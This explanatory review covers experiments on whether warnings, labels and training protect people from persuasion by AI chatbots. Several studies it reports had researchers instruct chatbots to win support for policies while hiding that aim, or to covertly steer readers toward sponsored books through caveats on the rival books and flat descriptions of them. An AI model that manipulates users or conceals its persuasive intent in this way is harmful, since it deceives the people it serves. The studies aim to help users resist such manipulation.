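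Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies inoculation theory to teaching people about AI. He contrasts inoculation with what McGuire called a supportive defence, which strengthens a belief without showing people an attack on it. McGuire found supportive defences weaker than inoculation, as did later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Komissarov therefore expects students who have only heard that AI invents facts to be less resistant than students it has fooled once. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested with AI.

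A plain forewarning creates the threat but leaves people to find their own refutation. Before asking about the coat, Tom could read any of these messages:

- An identity label: "You are talking to an AI."
- A forewarning: "This assistant can argue convincingly for a wrong price."
- A supportive defence: "A percentage cut always applies to the current price."
- An inoculation: "You may read that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out. But if a price of 100 rises by 50% and then falls by 50%, it goes up to 150 and down to 75. Work out each change in money."

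The forewarning might make Tom look for a trick, but he would find only a reason he already believes. The inoculation uses an example to show him the mistake. The example is weakened because the mistake is easier to see at 50% than at 20%.

McGuire's theory assumes that people start with a sound belief and need to protect it. Tom doesn't start with one, since he would have said "unchanged" even without the assistant. For him, the inoculation is a lesson that corrects a mistake. Komissarov notices a similar mismatch with his students, who have no existing belief to protect and instead need to learn when to trust an AI's answer.

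To inoculate users against a particular argument, a designer must also know the mistake in advance, and a designer who knew that the assistant gets such prices wrong could correct the assistant instead. Many researchers now inoculate people against manipulative techniques instead of particular arguments, since the techniques recur across topics. Komissarov describes a field experiment in which Roozenbeek and colleagues showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million users in YouTube's advertising slots. The videos gave weakened examples of techniques such as emotional language and scapegoating, and people who watched them became better at identifying manipulative content.

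Komissarov also cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that the protection extends to arguments the inoculation did not mention. This wider protection is useful only if people carry over the right lesson. A price that rises by 25% and then falls by 20% ends up unchanged. Tom will accept that answer if he remembers to work out each change in money, but he will reject it if he remembers only that percentages don't cancel.

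### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults each chat with a version of GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policy proposals. They instructed the chatbot to win support for the proposal with facts and evidence, and to hide this aim.

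One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the chatbot as an AI. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instructions, including an instruction to conceal its purpose. All participants rated their support for the proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points when people knew the chatbot's intent. The AI label probably failed because 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI.

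People who had read about the chatbot's intent also reported more counterarguing, such as looking for flaws in its arguments, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They found the chatbot more manipulative and rated it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not reliably angrier. They kept taking part, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

The card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose proposals on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so the size of the reduction may differ on other topics.

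A warning may not need to describe the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political topic with a language model that argued against their view, or took a random side if they had no clear view. Beforehand, some read a short general warning that language models can sound confident when they are wrong or one-sided, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

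The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% on average (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance.

When Orchinik and Rand averaged points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They had used percentages because the AI had moved people much further on some topics than on others. It is also unclear which part of the general warning worked, because it mentioned honest mistakes as well as manipulation.

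The AI's influence fell by about half in both the UK and American experiments, although the UK participants learned exactly what their chatbot would do and some of the American participants learned only what chatbots in general can do. Both kinds of message were about the motives behind a conversation, which the AI label left out. Information about a chatbot's faults does not always have this effect, since the sycophancy banners described earlier did little to reduce the chatbot's influence.

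### Warnings about sponsored books

Advance warning did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. In one version, participants read in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one.

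After choosing, participants reported whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
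| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the warning, the promotion had added about 41 points to the 20% expected from random choice. If the warning had halved that influence, as in the political experiments, about 41% of the warned group would have picked a sponsored book. The confidence interval for that group runs from 51% to 60%, so an effect of that size is unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because the warned group took part in a separate study a few weeks after the unwarned one.

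Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot was arguing. Its tactics were also hard to rebut. The two most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the books without sponsors and describing those books briefly and flatly. Looking for flaws in the praise for a sponsored book does not reveal what the chatbot left out about the others.

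The participants may also have had less reason to resist than people who discussed politics, who often had a view to defend. Few readers have an opinion about a book they have just come across. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit a reader as any other. A warned reader who liked the description could reasonably take the book anyway.

Warned readers still lacked information that mattered to them. At the end, Salvi and colleagues explained the steering in full and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in both the warned and unwarned groups.

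### Teaching people how persuasion works

Training takes longer than a warning and may leave people with a skill. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a game in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, learn to imitate good answers, and choose between two replies to earn a reward. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. The game therefore contains mild examples of persuasion, as an inoculation does, although most of it concerns how language models work.

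In the experiment, 274 American adults played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to an AI that asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended a "featured" hotel. Playing the game reduced the odds of giving in by 42%. If half would otherwise have given in, 37% would do so after playing the game. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

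Players gave in less often in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, so the game may have made them more resistant to every request. Fan and colleagues see signs of a more selective response. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than people who had watched the video ($72 against $63) and less to the AI that asked for money for no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused.

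In the experiment where a chatbot steered people's plans for a trip to Paris, Poonsiriwong and colleagues also trained some participants beforehand. Thirty people read definitions of five manipulative patterns, and another 30 read the definitions and also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The two groups followed the chatbot's steering 60% and 59% of the time, compared with 72% for people with no preparation, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing an example made no visible difference, although other research on inoculation suggests it should help.

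Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested training for judging factual claims. They used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and fear. They then gave 749 American adults one of four briefings or none. The full briefing explained the strategies, let people practise on three claims with feedback, and reminded them that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Each participant then rated the believability of seven true claims and 13 false ones written by GPT-4o, from 1 to 7.

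The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on topics unfamiliar to participants (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 on familiar ones. Average belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so there was no sign that participants became sceptical of everything. The gain on unfamiliar topics is encouraging because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, but its true size could be close to zero.

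Guo and colleagues included the reminder because readers who have learned about persuasion strategies might distrust any claim that uses one. When they gave the briefings to two language models without the reminder, one became worse at telling true claims from false ones because it rated true claims as less believable. People who learned the strategies without the reminder did not react this way.

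### Better judgment or just more doubt

Most research on whether inoculation improves discernment concerns misinformation in news and on social media, and the results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. They also cite five studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 people in total. Participants got better at identifying the technique, but got better at telling true from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Guo and colleagues mention a reanalysis of inoculation games, which found that the games made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

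Another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), covers 42 studies with 42,530 people. Only 12 of the studies measured how well people could tell credible from false information, and 35 measured outcomes immediately after the inoculation, so it is stronger evidence about first reactions than about lasting discernment. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues raise serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (2025). Lu, Hu and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, clarified their methods in *Correction* (2025), stating for example that not all the included studies were randomised trials. They report that leaving out the one quasi-experimental study gives comparable results.

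In an exploratory analysis of its experiment, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that people given an inoculation focused on accuracy were slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. Their judgments of true statements and of false statements on the other side did not change meaningfully.

Learning to spot a persuasion technique can fail to improve judgment because true messages use the same techniques. A flood warning appeals to fear, and a doctor's advice appeals to authority. An AI's right answers can be as confident and flattering as its wrong ones. People who reject messages for using these techniques will therefore reject some true ones, unless they also ask whether the claims are right.

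### When the AI has no wish to persuade

Most of the experiments in this section measured how much an AI changed people's attitudes or choices when researchers told it to persuade them. Policy proposals and book choices have no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a warning produced blanket scepticism, halving an assistant's influence whether it was right or wrong. If users would otherwise accept 70% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, and the AI were right in 90 of 100 disagreements with them, the warning would prevent them from accepting three wrong answers and about 32 correct ones. Reducing an AI's influence is a reasonable goal when it is trying to manipulate people, but could do more harm than good when it is usually right and sometimes mistaken.

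An honest assistant also has no hidden purpose to reveal. Nobody told Tom's assistant to convince him that the price was unchanged, so a card describing such an intention would be false. A general warning would still apply because it covers honest mistakes, but Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when an AI changes factual beliefs instead of political attitudes.

A few studies come closer to this case. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) showed 419 people answers from GPT-3.5, some accurate and some that the researchers had prompted it to falsify. A fixed warning about possible inaccuracies lowered ratings of the false answers without significantly lowering ratings of the accurate ones. The warning thus improved discernment on factual questions, but only slightly, and participants only rated answers they had not asked for.

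*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) cites a 2025 preprint with a less encouraging result, stated in its title: "Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations".

Designers could also warn people about the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. Tom might learn, for instance, that the assistant often makes mistakes when one percentage follows another, though this wouldn't tell him the right answer. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that teaching such patterns helped people anticipate a model's errors but did not make the decisions of people and AI together more accurate.

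No experiment here gave users a weakened version of a mistaken argument along with its refutation and then measured how often they accepted an honest assistant's right and wrong answers. Researchers could test this with the two prices. Some people would first read the example with the 50% changes, some only a forewarning, and some nothing. All would then see the assistant answer "unchanged" for the coat, where it is wrong, and for the price that rises by 25% and falls by 20%, where it is right. A useful inoculation would reduce acceptance of the wrong answer without reducing acceptance of the right one.

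### Arguing back or trusting the source less

A warning could reduce an AI's influence in two ways. It could prompt people to look for counterarguments, which would make it a remedy for persuasion. Or it could lower the AI's credibility, so that people give the answer less weight without examining it, which would make it a remedy for deference too.

The increase in counterarguing that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found only weakly supports the first possibility. They asked about counterarguing after people had reported their final attitudes, so someone whose view had hardly changed might have concluded that they must have been arguing back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't establish a causal chain.

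Two results suggest that AI's influence doesn't fall because people lose trust in AI in general. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced persuasion with no significant loss of general trust. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, trust fell by about the same amount after the game as after the video, so the loss of trust can't easily explain why the players were harder to persuade than the viewers.

People can, however, keep their trust in AI in general while distrusting a particular chatbot. Participants in the UK experiment who knew the chatbot's intent rated it as colder and more manipulative, and they may have given less weight to whatever it told them. The experiments measured either general trust or opinions of one chatbot after the conversation, and neither measure shows whether this caused the drop in persuasion.

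An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the quality of the arguments. A warning should weaken bad arguments more than good ones if it makes people look for flaws, but weaken both about equally if it makes them discount the source. Orchinik and Rand varied the style of argument in their first experiment, where the AI used either facts or emotional appeals. They found no sign that the warnings' effect differed across their comparisons, but this doesn't separate the explanations, because factual arguments aren't always better than emotional ones.

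If a warning prompted Tom to argue back, he would still need to know enough to find the flaw, and the warning alone would not teach him that the second 20% applies to a larger sum. If a warning lowered Ruth's opinion of the assistant, she might stop copying its answers into her notes without having to find a flaw, but she would then also hesitate over the right ones, because she judges them all by their source.
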